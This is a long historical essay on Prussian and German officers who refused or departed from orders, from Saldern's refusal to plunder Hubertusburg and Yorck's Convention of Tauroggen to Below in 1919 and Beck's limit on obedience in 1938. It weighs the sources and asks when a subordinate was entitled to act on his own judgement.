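One of the two accounts may be wrong, more likely Küster's. He was writing three decades later about a meeting he had not attended, while Götze reported within the year on events in his own workplace and dated them as he went. If the king saw Saldern a few days earlier, in the middle of January, everything else in Küster's account can stand. Alternatively, a first party may already have been at work on the 18th, and the king may have wanted Saldern, who was good at packing, to take over. But then Frederick would have had little reason to tell him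 to move in silence and surround the building. The disagreement casts doubt on Küster's dates, but much less on the refusal, which does not depend on the exact day.

Götze's papers may contain more about Marwitz. In 2015 Legal and Legal published a booklet, *George Samuel Götzes Hubertusburg-Marwitz*, so a Marwitz seems to have had some connection with the palace. If he was there, that might help explain how the family came to believe he had refused an order to plunder it, but it would not show that he had.

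### Declining without putting anything in its place

Frederick told Saldern what to take, where the money would go and why he was doing it, and repeated his reasons when Saldern objected. Like the major told to plunder the miller's house, Saldern would have had no excuse under Sonnenberger's test. By the end of the conversation the king knew everything relevant that Saldern knew, including that Saldern thought the order dishonourable, and he still wanted it carried out.

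Seydlitz's refusal, if he did refuse, was justified only if he was right about the Russians and the king's priorities, but Saldern's could be justified even if the reprisal was good policy and would have brought the elector to the negotiating table. The chaplains recognized this. According to Küster, they concluded that neither Saldern nor the king was in the wrong, and that Saldern might have given the same order himself if he had been king. Their position is coherent because the king had the right to decide whether Prussia should take revenge on the elector, and Saldern claimed only that he could not carry it out himself, though it may look like an evasion by clergymen in the king's pay.

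By declining the order and doing nothing more, he avoided having to guess at the king's purpose. He could instead have marched to Hubertusburg, sealed the doors, and sent the elector an inventory with a demand for compensation. That might have been wiser than looting, but he would have been pursuing his own policy in the king's name, on the assumption that Frederick wanted redress more than revenge, and that assumption could have been wrong.

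Saldern's refusal also left the king in control. He refused to Frederick's face, before taking any soldiers to the palace, and pointed out that someone else could go. Finding a replacement took the king a day at most. If Saldern had agreed and then stalled, or hidden the best porcelain, Frederick would have gone on believing that his orders were being followed.

This depended on circumstances. The king had other officers, and plundering the palace could wait. At Zorndorf, nobody else beside the ravine could have taken Seydlitz's place, so if he had simply declined to charge, he would have decided the matter for everyone. The number of officers who refuse matters too. If every officer in Leipzig had given Saldern's answer, the army would in effect have vetoed the king's policy, even though each man spoke only for himself.

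Saldern's refusal did not save Hubertusburg, because it left the king free to give the order to someone else, and it may even have made things worse. Küster thought that the scandals "would not have happened under Saldern". A critic could fairly argue from this that if the plundering was going to happen anyway, it was better done by an honest man who would keep a packing list and see that the money reached the wounded. On this view, Saldern protected his own honour at the Saxons' expense.

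The critic's argument has two good replies. Saldern could not know who would replace him or how badly that man would behave, and the same argument would lead every decent officer to accept every indecent job, since someone worse is nearly always available. These replies seem sufficient when only furniture is at stake, but they would be harder to accept if lives depended on who carried out the order. Carlyle notes that the palace was soon in order again, and Prussia, Austria and Saxony made peace there in February 1763.

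This sense of honour had narrow limits. In the reply attributed to him, Marwitz allows that plundering might be fit work for a lesser regiment, and Saldern was content for the king to find someone else. Modern law forbids any soldier to pillage, whereas these officers were saying that pillage was beneath them. That same winter Frederick's collectors were extorting money from Leipzig. They locked up about a hundred of its leading merchants and more than once had soldiers line up with torches as if to burn the city. The British envoy Mitchell thought the king's treatment of the Saxons inhuman, according to Legal and Legal. If the officer commanding those soldiers had scruples, they are not part of the tradition.

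### The other Marwitz and the camp at Hochkirch

Some refusals were based on military judgement rather than honour. In October 1758, seven weeks after Zorndorf, Frederick camped at Hochkirch in Saxony, very close to a larger Austrian army, which surprised and beat him there. His adjutant Georg Wilhelm von der Marwitz, a major and quartermaster, had duties that included laying out camps. Fontane relates that Marwitz refused to mark out this one on the site the king had chosen, because the position seemed exposed to attack. He lost the king's favour and did not get the Pour le Mérite, the Prussian decoration for bravery.

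Like Saldern, this Marwitz declined to act and did not set up a camp elsewhere. But his reason was military. A camp is meant to keep an army safe while it rests, and he thought this one would not. Unlike Saldern, he therefore had to assume that Frederick would have wanted another site if he had properly understood the danger. This was a bold assumption, because the king could see the ground and the Austrians as well as his quartermaster could, and he may have understood the risk and decided to take it. The Austrian attack proved Marwitz right about the camp, but we cannot tell from it whether Frederick had overlooked the danger or knowingly accepted it.

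The refusal may never have happened. According to Henri de Catt, who served Frederick and apparently had the story from Marwitz himself, Marwitz obediently laid out an earlier camp. The king, who had long wanted an excuse to reprimand him, called it detestable and against all common sense, and put him under house arrest until after the battle. Frederick then arranged the camp at Hochkirch himself and told Marwitz to learn from it. The nephew who wrote the epitaph at Friedersdorf was also a distant relative of this Marwitz, and in his version Marwitz objected to the king's orders and was not punished.

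De Catt's account deserves the most trust because it is the closest to Marwitz and makes him less of a hero than the others do. But it gives only Marwitz's side of a quarrel with the king, whom he had every reason to present as spiteful, and he died of a fever the following July. If the account is true, Marwitz, who is famous for refusing to lay out the camp at Hochkirch, was already under arrest when the king laid it out.

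## Letters and treaty terms: Yorck at Tauroggen in 1812

General Yorck's decision to take his corps out of Napoleon's war is far better documented than the refusals of Saldern and the Marwitzes. Eckardt's *York und Paulucci* prints his correspondence with the governor of Riga, the Marquis Paulucci, which runs from November 1812 until after Yorck had signed the convention, together with Paulucci's reports to Tsar Alexander I. Paulucci's side of the story should be read with some caution, because he selected the papers himself, considered the convention his own work, and gave copies to Garlieb Merkel, a journalist who had written propaganda for him. Yorck, however, wrote his letters before he knew whether he would become famous or be shot for what he did.

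(The Russians used a calendar twelve days behind the western one. All dates here are western.)

### The corps before Riga

After Prussia's defeat in 1806, Napoleon kept garrisons in several of its fortresses, and in February 1812 he obliged King Frederick William III to sign a treaty joining his war against Russia. The treaty required Prussia to supply 20,000 men. Zhuchkov points out in *В конце двенадцатого года* ("At the End of 1812") that these men took their orders from French commanders. They made up most of Marshal Macdonald's X Corps, which spent the summer and autumn outside Riga, far from the main campaign. Yorck took command of them in early September.

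The front was quiet. Fröhlich notes that the Prussians and Russians had agreed on a line between them to avoid useless bloodshed, and that the French knew and approved. The French did not, however, know about the letters. Yorck and Macdonald quarrelled so badly over supplies and discipline that they stopped dealing with each other.

### Five weeks of letters

Paulucci opened on 14 November with two proposals. Yorck could arrest Macdonald, join the Russians and march to free his king, or he could withdraw behind the river Memel, say he was covering the Prussian frontier, and refuse any other movement the French demanded. If Yorck would not act without the king, he could forward the letter to Berlin. Paulucci cited La Romana, a Spanish general who had taken his troops out of Napoleon's service in 1808. He did not mention that he had done something similar himself. As an Austrian major in command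 of Cattaro, on the Adriatic, he had handed the fortress to the Russians on his own authority when Austria ceded it to France, and had then joined the Russian army.

Yorck replied on 20 November that a man of experience must never risk the interests of his king and country by an independent or premature act. He wrote that La Romana's case was different because La Romana had known for certain what his country could expect from its new ally.

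Paulucci had no good answer to this, because the Tsar had not yet told him what he could promise. On 1 December he nevertheless proposed a formal treaty and claimed to have full powers from the Tsar, though Eckardt shows from Paulucci's reports that he was still waiting for them. A few days later he admitted to the Tsar that he should not have continued the talks. He and Yorck were discussing their monarchs' future policy without the authority to settle it.

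Yorck had by then sent his most trusted adjutant, Major Seydlitz (not the cavalry general of Zorndorf), to Berlin for instructions. On 8 December he gave Paulucci his fullest reasons for waiting. He argued that his 12,000 or 13,000 men could do little to stop the main French army, which was retreating far away, and that Napoleon might welcome an excuse to crush Prussia. If Yorck acted alone, he thought, the king would have to flee the country, the army would scatter, and "the state would be lost". Prussia had to act as a whole and under a single will. Yorck added that the French were watching him closely and that he expected to lose his command.

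The same day, a lieutenant Yorck had sent to Vilna returned with an eyewitness account of the French army in ruins. Yorck passed the news to Macdonald, who seemed not to believe it.

Paulucci answered point by point on 11 December. He argued that Napoleon would destroy Prussia whether or not it gave him an excuse, but would first bring his army home and rebuild it, so waiting was the dangerous course. He said there was no time to hear from Berlin and that Yorck should decide on his own responsibility. If the king could not protect Yorck afterwards, he would find asylum in Russia. Yorck wrote back on 16 December that he agreed about the goal but still had doubts about the timing and the means. He described himself as a mere subordinate general whom nobody told about operations.

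In these letters Yorck argued carefully against unauthorized political initiative, yet he soon became its best-known example. Paulucci suspected him of playing for time, and perhaps he was, but he had asked for instructions. Seydlitz confirmed in a letter that he had taken Paulucci's proposals to the king.

### From Mitau to the mill

Napoleon's chief of staff signed the order for Macdonald to retreat on 9 December. The Prussian major who carried it stopped in Tilsit to see his fiancée, then made a detour to avoid the Cossacks, and delivered it on the night of 17 December. Yorck left his headquarters at Mitau on the 20th, in about twenty degrees of frost. Macdonald hurried ahead with the French division and some of the Prussians. Yorck and General Kleist followed with two Prussian columns and a long train of wagons, and fell two days' march behind.

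At about four in the afternoon on Christmas Day, Kleist ran into Russian cavalry on the hills near Koltyniany. Macdonald was some 50 kilometres ahead, and the Prussians now lost contact with him. The Russian commander, General Diebitsch, proposed talks.

The next morning Count Dohna, a Prussian in Russian service, arrived with a letter from Paulucci and a copy of an assurance from the Tsar. Alexander was ready to sign a treaty with the king and promise not to lay down his arms until Prussia had gained enough territory to recover its pre-1806 place among the powers. This answered half of Yorck's objection about La Romana, because it told him what Prussia could expect from Russia but not whether Prussia wanted it.

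Paulucci also offered an arrangement that did not require Yorck to change sides. The corps could take up quarters in Courland, the Russian province it was leaving, and promise not to attack for two months. If the two courts had reached no agreement by then, Yorck could rejoin the nearest Prussian or French corps.

Dohna stayed with the Prussians for a day and a night and reported to Paulucci on the 28th. He wrote that Yorck had not been sorry to find the road blocked and was inclined to accept, but wanted "an appearance of necessity". Yorck was therefore moving towards Tilsit in short marches, hoping that a larger Russian force under Count Wittgenstein would get there first. Nobody had fired a shot since the 26th.

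Clausewitz, who had left the Prussian army for the Russian earlier that year, negotiated for Diebitsch in the last two days. In Eckardt's account, he visited Yorck on the night of the 28th and took back Yorck's agreement to sign if the Russians occupied Tilsit and closed the road to Neustadt. Seydlitz at last arrived from Berlin on the morning of the 29th, but without a clear order. That afternoon Clausewitz returned to Yorck with letters about the Russian advance that seemed to show the conditions were met, and Yorck told him, "You have me."

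The same day, Yorck wrote to Paulucci that he had made up his mind. He complained that the Russians had moved so slowly that he had to take "freely a resolution to which I would have liked to see myself forced". He signed the convention towards noon on 30 December, in a mill at Poscherun near Tauroggen.

### What he signed

The convention made the corps neutral and gave it a strip of Prussian territory between Tilsit, Memel and the coastal lagoon, where it would wait for the king's orders. In the second article Yorck promised that his troops would not fight against Russia for two months, whatever the king decided, but he made no such promise about France. The third article gave the corps free passage if the king withheld the "allerhöchste Bestimmung". This phrase probably refers to the king's approval of the convention, since *allerhöchst* ("most high") was the ordinary court word for anything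 that came from a monarch, though Fröhlich takes it to mean an alliance with Russia.

If the king had rejected the Tauroggen convention on 10 January and ordered Yorck's corps back to Macdonald, the Russians would have had to let it go, but the corps could not have fought them until the end of February. The king's treaty with Napoleon committed these soldiers to the war against Russia, and Yorck had prevented the king from using them in it for two months.

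Yorck told Paulucci that he had signed on the terms Paulucci had offered. Eckardt points out that this was untrue of the territorial terms. Paulucci had offered quarters on Russian soil, and none of his letters proposed Tilsit or Memel. Diebitsch was in a hurry to conclude the agreement, and Yorck probably used this to get more than Paulucci had offered.

Paulucci, who had just captured Memel and had hoped to sign the convention himself, was furious. He ordered that Yorck's troops be kept out of the town and advised the Tsar to accustom the occupied Prussian districts imperceptibly to the idea of annexation. The Tsar overruled him in January, after Yorck had appealed for help, but the Russians did not leave Memel until March. Yorck had therefore run a risk that his letters hardly discuss. He could answer for his own men but could not hold the Russians to their side of the bargain, and if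 they had kept East Prussia, he would have been partly responsible.

### Repudiation and acquittal

Yorck justified himself to the king in a letter from Tilsit on 3 January. He called himself a calm man who did not meddle in politics. He argued that every loyal servant had a duty to follow circumstances while affairs took their ordinary course. But circumstances had now produced an opportunity that would never return, and it was equally a duty to use it. He asked whether he should advance against the "real enemy", meaning France, or whether politics required the king to condemn him. If condemned, he would wait for the bullet on the execution ground as calmly as on the battlefield.

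Yorck's offer resembles the one in the Seydlitz story, but we have Yorck's in writing. His justification is also quite different. Seydlitz, if the story is true, knew something about the ground that Frederick could not see, whereas Yorck wrote about Prussia's chance to change its foreign policy, which the king and his ministers had been considering for weeks.

Frederick William was relieved at first. He and his chancellor, Hardenberg, supposed that Yorck had surrendered to superior force, which would have taken the troops out of the war without giving Napoleon a grievance. The king's son, later Wilhelm I, remembered that his father stayed in a visibly good mood. When it became clear that Yorck had acted deliberately, the king could no longer approve, at least in public, because French troops were stationed in Berlin and Prussia was still France's ally.

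The king repudiated the convention, dismissed Yorck and ordered his arrest. In the usual account, he named Kleist as the new commander and sent an aide, Major Natzmer, to deliver the order. The Russians would not let Natzmer through to Yorck, and he went on to the Tsar with a secret message about a possible alliance. The king was therefore exploring Yorck's policy even while disowning him. Yorck learned of his dismissal from the newspapers and kept his command, announcing that no Prussian general had ever received his orders that way.

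Yorck had promised to accept the king's verdict, but when an unfavourable one appeared in print, he ignored it on procedural grounds. This is the weakest point in his claim to have submitted to judgement. He could reasonably suspect that the French had dictated the notice, but he was again deciding for himself what the king really meant.

A commission of inquiry cleared Yorck in March 1813. By then the king had left Berlin for Breslau, out of reach of the French garrison, and had allied himself with Russia. Fröhlich attributes the acquittal mainly to these circumstances. The Prussian public and the Russians regarded Yorck as the man who had started the alliance, and a conviction would have alarmed them at the worst possible moment. The acquittal is good evidence that the king needed Yorck in March, but it has very little bearing on whether a Prussian general was entitled to sign such a convention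 in December. If the king had stayed with Napoleon, a court could have convicted Yorck on the same facts.

### Did the Russians force him?

Zhuchkov thinks historians have given Yorck too much credit. In his view, Yorck signed the convention because the Russians had trapped him, and writers have wrongly presented a Russian military success as something Prussia gave freely.

Zhuchkov's description of the march is the best part of his argument. Yorck lost 800 men to sickness, straggling and desertion on the first day. More than a third of the Prussians were ahead with Macdonald, and others had gone to Königsberg by way of Memel, along with the medical units, the workshops and most of the ammunition. Zhuchkov calculates that on Christmas Day Yorck and Kleist had at most 7,000 men under arms, strung out over twenty kilometres of icy road, with 32 guns and about 300 horsemen. He counts 10,800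 Russians against them, with 44 guns and some 3,000 cavalry. The Prussian cavalry tried to drive the Russians off and lost 94 men killed or captured. If Yorck had tried to march on, he would have lost his baggage first, then his guns, and within a few days most of his men.

Fröhlich considers the position not dangerous at all, because Diebitsch had only an advance guard. That judgment seems too simple given these figures, since a general with 300 tired horsemen and little ammunition had good reason to negotiate.

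But Zhuchkov overstates the Russian strength. More than 9,000 of the 10,800 men he counts belonged to General Lewis's corps, which was still coming up from behind, and only its advance guard had arrived. Paulucci's report to the Tsar places Lewis himself at Telsche, well to the north, on the 26th. The figure for Lewis's corps also dates from 20 December, so it doesn't deduct any losses the Russians later suffered on the same freezing roads, while the Prussian figure accounts for such losses.

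The larger problem is that over the next four days Yorck marched slowly so that the Russians could get ahead of him, and then made their occupation of Tilsit a condition of signing. He would have had no reason to do this if he had already been surrounded, and the encirclement was still incomplete when he signed. By Zhuchkov's own account, Macdonald was in Tilsit on 31 December, and a Russian general was trying to detain him there with talks until it was complete. On 1 January Yorck told Paulucci that "major reasons" had kept him from restoring communication with the French division, which implies that he thought he might have managed it.

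Zhuchkov sets these letters aside because they do not directly concern the signing, although Yorck wrote one the day before. A better reason for caution is that Yorck was writing to a Russian, and he would get more gratitude as a willing friend than as a beaten opponent. To the French, he had every reason to plead necessity. His slow marches and his conditions are harder to explain away, and they fit what he told Paulucci. The Russians gave him a real military reason to negotiate, and he then used it as cover for a decision he could still have avoided.

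Clausewitz also described Yorck as an old soldier who sincerely wanted to leave the French and was trying to save appearances. Most later accounts of the last two days depend on Clausewitz's history of the campaign, but he was hardly a neutral witness. He had given up his Prussian career rather than serve Napoleon, he had two brothers in Yorck's corps, and he had helped to negotiate the convention that proved him right. Yorck's biographer Droysen thought that Clausewitz's long membership of a rival group in the Prussian opposition had clouded his judgement of people. Even without Clausewitz's account, Dohna's report and Yorck's own letters support the conclusion that Yorck was willing to leave the French.

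Clausewitz also believed that without the convention the Russian advance would have ended at the Prussian border. Zhuchkov replies that Marshal Murat, whom Napoleon had left in command, never seriously meant to defend East Prussia, and that Russian columns were already passing south of Königsberg on their way to the Vistula. This is a useful correction, since Clausewitz was praising an agreement he had helped negotiate. But Murat had been counting on Macdonald and Yorck to deter an attack on Königsberg, and he left the city on 1 January after hearing about Tauroggen, so the convention probably hastened a retreat that was coming anyway.

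### Was there a secret order?

If the king had secretly told Yorck to sign the convention, Yorck would not have been disobeying him. Friedrich Thimme argued in 1905 that Frederick William was the convention's "intellectual author". His main evidence was a diary and an 1838 letter by Ludwig von Wrangel, who had been one of the king's aides.

Wrangel wrote that the king had sent him to the corps in August 1812 with spoken instructions. If the French retreated from Russia, the Prussians were to separate from them, withdraw to the fortress of Graudenz on the Vistula, and keep out both the French and the Russians. Yorck had just taken command and was reluctant to act on a spoken message, but Wrangel claimed to have persuaded him after two weeks. Wrangel concluded that Yorck had merely followed orders at Tauroggen.

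Even if all of this were true, it would not support the conclusion, because an order to shut the corps up in a fortress would not have been an order to sign an agreement with the enemy. The military historian Holleben had already observed that Yorck's act would have been a direct and serious breach of such instructions. In a 1907 dissertation, Andrees found that the instructions contradicted themselves and judged both them and the diary to be forgeries, and another scholar, Voss, agreed. Zhuchkov reports all this in a note, but in his main text he treats the order to retire to Graudenz as a fact.

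The letters to Paulucci also count against Thimme. Yorck might have concealed a secret order from a Russian, but with such an order he would not have needed to send Seydlitz to Berlin and wait three weeks for an answer. In 1926 Walter Elze re-examined the dispute and concluded that Yorck had acted on his own authority. According to Fröhlich, nobody has seriously challenged that conclusion since.

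### The king's silence and the king's purpose

Yorck was already under orders at Tauroggen. The treaty of February placed his corps under French command, the king had not withdrawn from it, and Macdonald had told the corps to retreat with him. Yorck's best-known defence is that he had asked for orders and received none. Fröhlich accepts this, and adds that Yorck always hoped he was acting as the king would wish. But when a superior does not reply to a request to change an order, the order normally stands. If the major at the bridge asked permission to make a truce and heard nothing, he would have no more right to make one than before he asked.

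Sonnenberger's test for departing from an order is meant for a subordinate who is cut off from his superior and has to work out what the superior would have replied. Yorck could not appeal to it, because Seydlitz had presented Paulucci's offer to King Frederick William, who had not accepted it.

A more persuasive reading of the silence is that the king was probably keeping his choice open. A written order to change sides could have cost him his throne if the French had intercepted it. But if he had wanted to remain loyal to Napoleon, he could safely and easily have forbidden the correspondence and replaced the general, and he did not. He may even have wanted a general he could disown. Even so, a subordinate cannot treat an open choice as a decision for the side he prefers.

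The king's orders to General Bülow, who commanded in Königsberg, are a better guide to what the king wanted. On 21 December he told Bülow to move all his troops and recruits behind the Vistula. Bülow received the order on the 25th and marched out on 2 January, with some of his men disguised as peasants driving carts. The king evidently wanted to save his soldiers from both sides. Fröhlich likewise thinks the king hoped to escape into neutrality.

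By this standard, part of what Yorck did was a reasonable guess at what the king wanted. A neutral corps on Prussian soil, intact and waiting for orders, was close to what the king was arranging elsewhere. An exchange of letters with Berlin took about a fortnight. If Yorck had agreed to a truce only until the king replied, he would have saved his men and left the king with nearly all his earlier choices. The Russians might have refused, since Paulucci had asked for two months as well, but nothing in the letters shows that Yorck tried to get the shorter truce.

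Yorck promised to keep out of the war for two months whatever the king decided, so the promise cannot have been a guess at the king's wishes. Once Napoleon knew that a Prussian general had left him by choice, the king could hardly remain neutral between France and Russia. Napoleon promptly used the defection to justify calling up 350,000 men. On 8 December Yorck had warned that an independent step by him could drive the king from his country and destroy the state, yet he took such a step three weeks later, while the king was still in Berlin. The Tsar's assurance and the French collapse had improved the odds by then, but they had not given Yorck the authority he had told Paulucci he lacked.

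Historians have found Yorck's decision puzzling because he was so conservative an officer, who detested the Prussian reformers and rejoiced when the minister Stein fell in 1808. Peter Paret's 1966 explanation was that Yorck, though conservative in politics, was an innovator as a soldier and had trained light infantry to fight in open order and think for themselves. That may well explain why he was able to decide alone, but it does not justify the decision, because a skirmisher's freedom to choose how he fights does not extend to choosing the enemy.

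Yorck chose a goal on the king's behalf, and the king later adopted it. If Yorck had only been carrying out Frederick William's wishes, the king could have claimed the credit once Napoleon was beaten. Instead, the king avoided the subject after 1815. The Prussian state never recognized the convention as an official document, and it stayed among Yorck's private papers.

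## How later officers used Yorck's example

Frederick William III made Yorck a count and a field marshal. But the title, Yorck von Wartenburg, commemorates a battle Yorck won in October 1813, when Prussia and Russia were already allies. According to Fröhlich, the king later kept silent about the Convention of Tauroggen because the court connected it with the popular rising of 1813. The king had gained control of the rising only by letting his advisers push him to the head of it. After 1815 people at court regarded Yorck's action as indiscipline or even treason. As late as 1852 the military historian Heinrich Aster wrote that nobody could ever approve of it on military grounds.

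### Droysen's biography

Earlier writers had welcomed the results of the convention, but the historian Johann Gustav Droysen, in his life of Yorck (1851–52), praised the act itself. He believed there was a point at which an army "ceases only to obey", and he called Yorck's decision glorious precisely because Yorck could not justify it as a soldier. He thought posterity might condemn Yorck as a soldier but not as a patriot.

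Patriotism was a risky defence to make available to other officers. When an officer says that his order no longer served its purpose, his superior can check the purpose and the circumstances, but it is much less clear what would disprove a claim that he acted as a patriot.

In a letter of 1878, Droysen explained why he had written the book. He recalled that military friends in Berlin had told him in 1845 and 1846 about worrying symptoms in the army, which they blamed on influences from the throne. He decided to use Yorck as a typical figure, to show what was essential to the Prussian army and what it must not lose. Fröhlich links the book to the failed revolution of 1848–49, when Droysen feared that Frederick William IV would turn the army into a mindless instrument of the crown. By Droysen's dating, he had the idea before the revolution, so its failure can only have made the matter more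 urgent. He may have misremembered the dates after thirty years, but he had little reason to invent a political motive for a respected work of history.

Droysen also gave later readers a speech in which Yorck tells his officers that God's punishing hand has destroyed the French, that they can win back their independence by joining the Russians, and that anyone who disagrees may stay behind without losing his respect. Yorck adds that the king may forgive him if it goes well, but that if it goes badly, "my head is lost". The convention contained no alliance with the Russians, so either Yorck promised his officers more than he had signed, or somebody embellished the speech. Most short accounts of Tauroggen leave out the five weeks of letters to Paulucci, so Yorck seems to have acted on a patriotic impulse.

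Droysen had written about Yorck to keep the army from becoming too obedient to its king, but not all of his readers shared that concern. *Graf York von Wartenburg*, an article in the German political weekly *Die Grenzboten* prompted by the biography's third volume, recommends the war of liberation as an example so that Germans would be ready for the French, because a new Bonapartist empire was rising across the Rhine.

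### Friedrich Karl expects it to happen again

In 1860 Prince Friedrich Karl, a grandson of the king Yorck had disobeyed, wrote that the convention was not Yorck's work alone. He argued that the spirit of the Prussian officers, both those in Yorck's corps and those who had gone into Russian service, had morally forced Yorck into it. In his account, these officers were indifferent to the danger in which they placed the king, but their honour demanded the step, and they "set it above the duty of obedience". The prince thought that Prussian officers, and no others, were still capable of something similar, or even more capable because of Yorck's example.

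Yorck's letters to Paulucci show that he, at least, was not indifferent to the danger. Friedrich Karl may not have known the letters, because Eckardt did not publish them until 1865. The prince's version also removes much of Yorck's personal responsibility. Yorck did not claim in his defence to the king that his officers had forced him.

Saldern's honour had only kept him from plundering a palace himself, whereas Prince Friedrich Karl used the word in his essay for something that entitles officers to commit the king to a policy that might lose him his throne.

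It is hard to tell whether Friedrich Karl was boasting or warning his relatives. Either way, the passage is good evidence that by 1860 a senior officer of the royal family could describe Yorck's act as typical of Prussian officers rather than scandalous. It is weaker evidence of what those officers would have done, since Prussia was at peace and they did not face Yorck's choice.

The army was still proud of 1813 a century later. Friedrich Thimme, the historian who credited the king with the convention, watched the 1913 centenary celebrations in Berlin and wrote in a letter that the military wanted to present the liberation as its own work and to teach the ruling house that it was "a nothing beside the army". Thimme had a stake in the king's reputation and was describing a mood, so his letter should not carry too much weight. But it fits what Friedrich Karl had written half a century earlier.

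### General von Below and the Versailles treaty

In June 1919 a general proposed to do what Yorck had done. Hénin describes the crisis in *Juin 1919, l'Allemagne face au traité de Versailles* (2021). In May the Allies had presented peace terms that would transfer large parts of Prussia's eastern provinces to Poland. On 16 June they rejected the German counter-proposals and gave Germany five days to accept or face a new invasion. Some officials and officers in the east wanted to set up a separate state there, an *Oststaat*, which would not be bound by the treaty and could go on fighting the Poles.

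On 19 June the defence minister, Gustav Noske, met the army's leaders at Weimar, with 29 generals present. Otto von Below, who had beaten the Italians at Caporetto in 1917, now commanded a corps at Danzig. He and General von Lossberg threatened to rebel if the government ordered them to evacuate the ceded territories. Wilhelm Groener, who ran the high command on behalf of Field Marshal Hindenburg, replied that every officer had a duty to stand behind the minister. According to Fröhlich, Below finally offered to take the "Yorck role" if the government signed, though he would join a rising only if the high command approved.

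The National Assembly voted for the treaty on 22 June, by 237 to 138. The same day, Below wrote to Hindenburg asking him to lead a revolt. Hindenburg refused and removed Below from his post. The catalogue entry for Below's papers, Archivportal-D's *Amtliche Korrespondenz.- Otto v. Below mit verschiedenen militärischen Dienststellen*, dates his departure from the service to 24 June.

Unlike Yorck, who had waited weeks for an answer from Berlin, Below could not claim that he was cut off from the legitimate authority, because he could question the minister in person. Fröhlich points out that Below meant to set aside a legitimate government's decision, which would have been a putsch. Yorck did not know which side his king would choose, but Below's offer applied only if the government chose something he disliked, so he could not pretend to be guessing at its wishes.

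Below also had no information that Berlin lacked. Groener had sent officers to find out whether Germans would support a new war, and outside the east the answers were mostly discouraging. On the evening of the 19th, leaders from the eastern provinces reported that people in Silesia and Posen were tired too. In Danzig, where Below had his headquarters, the workers' council threatened to use force against any renewed fighting.

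Fröhlich also thinks that Below tried to shift the responsibility to the high command. A more generous reading is that, by asking for approval and announcing his plan in advance, Below gave his superiors the chance to stop him, which they did within days. But Hindenburg had no more right than Below to overrule the government and the Assembly. If Hindenburg had agreed, Below would have been part of a revolt led by the head of the army, in which no single general would have had to answer for his own decision as Yorck had offered to do.

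Hindenburg had not made the choice easy for officers like Below. In the statement he gave Groener for the government, he admitted that Germany could hardly expect to win in the west, but wrote that as a soldier he must prefer an honourable defeat to a shameful peace, which an officer could easily have taken as encouragement. When President Ebert asked the high command for a final opinion on 23 June, Hindenburg again left Groener to say that Germany had to accept the peace terms.

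Most of the army then obeyed. *Zwischen Revolution und Kapp-Putsch* (1977) includes an order of 28 June, the day Germany signed, in which the northern command told its border-guard officers that the army would not defend the ceded territories and that they should explain this to their men. But Hénin notes that in March 1920 leading supporters of the eastern plan joined Wolfgang Kapp's attempt to overthrow the republic.

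The publicist Edgar von Schmidt-Pauli drew an even looser comparison in 1936, when he likened Major Josef Bischoff to Yorck. Bischoff had commanded German volunteers in the Baltic after the First World War and tried to keep them there despite an order to bring them home. Schmidt-Pauli thought the analogy held because Bischoff, like Yorck, hoped to revive Germany with Russian help.

### Yorck in the Second World War

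In Hitler's Germany, writers praised Yorck but denied him credit for an independent decision. A 1934 preface to Droysen's biography of Yorck commended his sense of duty and "responsible obedience". The constitutional lawyer Ernst Rudolf Huber accepted a right to resist a monarch who damaged the nation's vital interests, but held that it belonged to the people, not the individual. On this view, Yorck had merely carried out the people's will. An officer could hardly use that argument against Hitler, who claimed to embody the people's will.

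In 1943 the National Committee for a Free Germany, an organization of German prisoners of war and exiled communists in the Soviet Union, appealed to the Wehrmacht (the German armed forces) to turn against Hitler. It named Stein, Arndt, Clausewitz and Yorck as models, writing that 130 years earlier they had appealed from Russia to the conscience of the German people, "over the heads of treacherous rulers". This reasonably describes Stein and Arndt, who had gone to Russia as exiles. It fits Yorck less well, because he had come as an enemy general and justified himself to his king.

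The Wehrmacht leadership called the prisoners' comparison with Yorck a particular impertinence. It claimed that Yorck and the others had called for a fight against France alongside their Russian ally, and had wanted only to support the king. But Russia was still the enemy when Yorck signed the Convention of Tauroggen, and the king repudiated what he had done. The prisoners presented Yorck as a rebel and the generals presented him as a loyal helper, and each had to leave out part of what he did.

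The prisoners were cut off from Berlin, but they already knew what Hitler wanted. They also could not take responsibility as Yorck had, because they were out of reach of a German court and the soldiers who followed their advice would have run most of the risk.

Claus von Stauffenberg may also have appealed to Tauroggen in private that year. On 26 January 1943, as the German army at Stalingrad was collapsing, he visited Field Marshal Erich von Manstein to win him over to the resistance. Manstein's aide, Alexander Stahlberg, wrote in a 1987 memoir that he was outside the room and heard Stauffenberg say "Tauroggen". After a pause, Manstein answered, very agitated, that Tauroggen had nothing at all to do with the present situation. Stauffenberg replied that he did not mean an approach to the Russians. He wanted to consider whether they should somehow create accomplished facts, and he added that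 "Tauroggen too contained the highest loyalty."

Stahlberg published this 44 years later, when both men were dead. He could well have remembered a single alarming word, but the exact reply is less certain. If he reported it correctly, Stauffenberg thought the name might move a Prussian field marshal, and Manstein understood it as a proposal to make a deal with Stalin. Later in the year of their conversation, a document on possible cooperation between the Western Allies and the Kreisau Circle, another resistance group, compared an approach to the West to Tauroggen.

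Stauffenberg's phrase about accomplished facts describes what Yorck did better than most of the other descriptions, because Yorck had limited what the king could do next. Stauffenberg's remark about loyalty is harder to apply to Yorck, who could profess loyalty to the king whose choices he was limiting and hoped that the king would approve. Stauffenberg could be loyal to Germany, but not to Hitler, whom he planned to remove.

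### Beck's limit on obedience

Ludwig Beck, chief of the army's General Staff, set out a limit on obedience in July 1938 without relying on Yorck. He believed that Hitler's plan to attack Czechoslovakia would lead to a general war that Germany would lose. In notes for a talk with the army's commander-in-chief, Walther von Brauchitsch, he wrote that the generals' obedience ended where their knowledge, conscience and responsibility forbade them to carry out an order. If nobody heeded their warnings, they had the right and the duty to resign. He thought that if they all resigned together, they would make the war impossible.

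Beck's rule is more useful to an officer than Yorck's example because it tells him to warn his superiors first and give up his post if they persist, without moving his troops or making agreements with a foreign power. But Beck combined two kinds of objection. An officer who resigns on grounds of conscience is refusing to take part, as Saldern did, while one who resigns because he *knows* that a war will fail is setting his own judgement against the government's. Beck also wanted the generals to resign together in order to stop the war, so he was asking them to exercise a political veto, though not to seize power.

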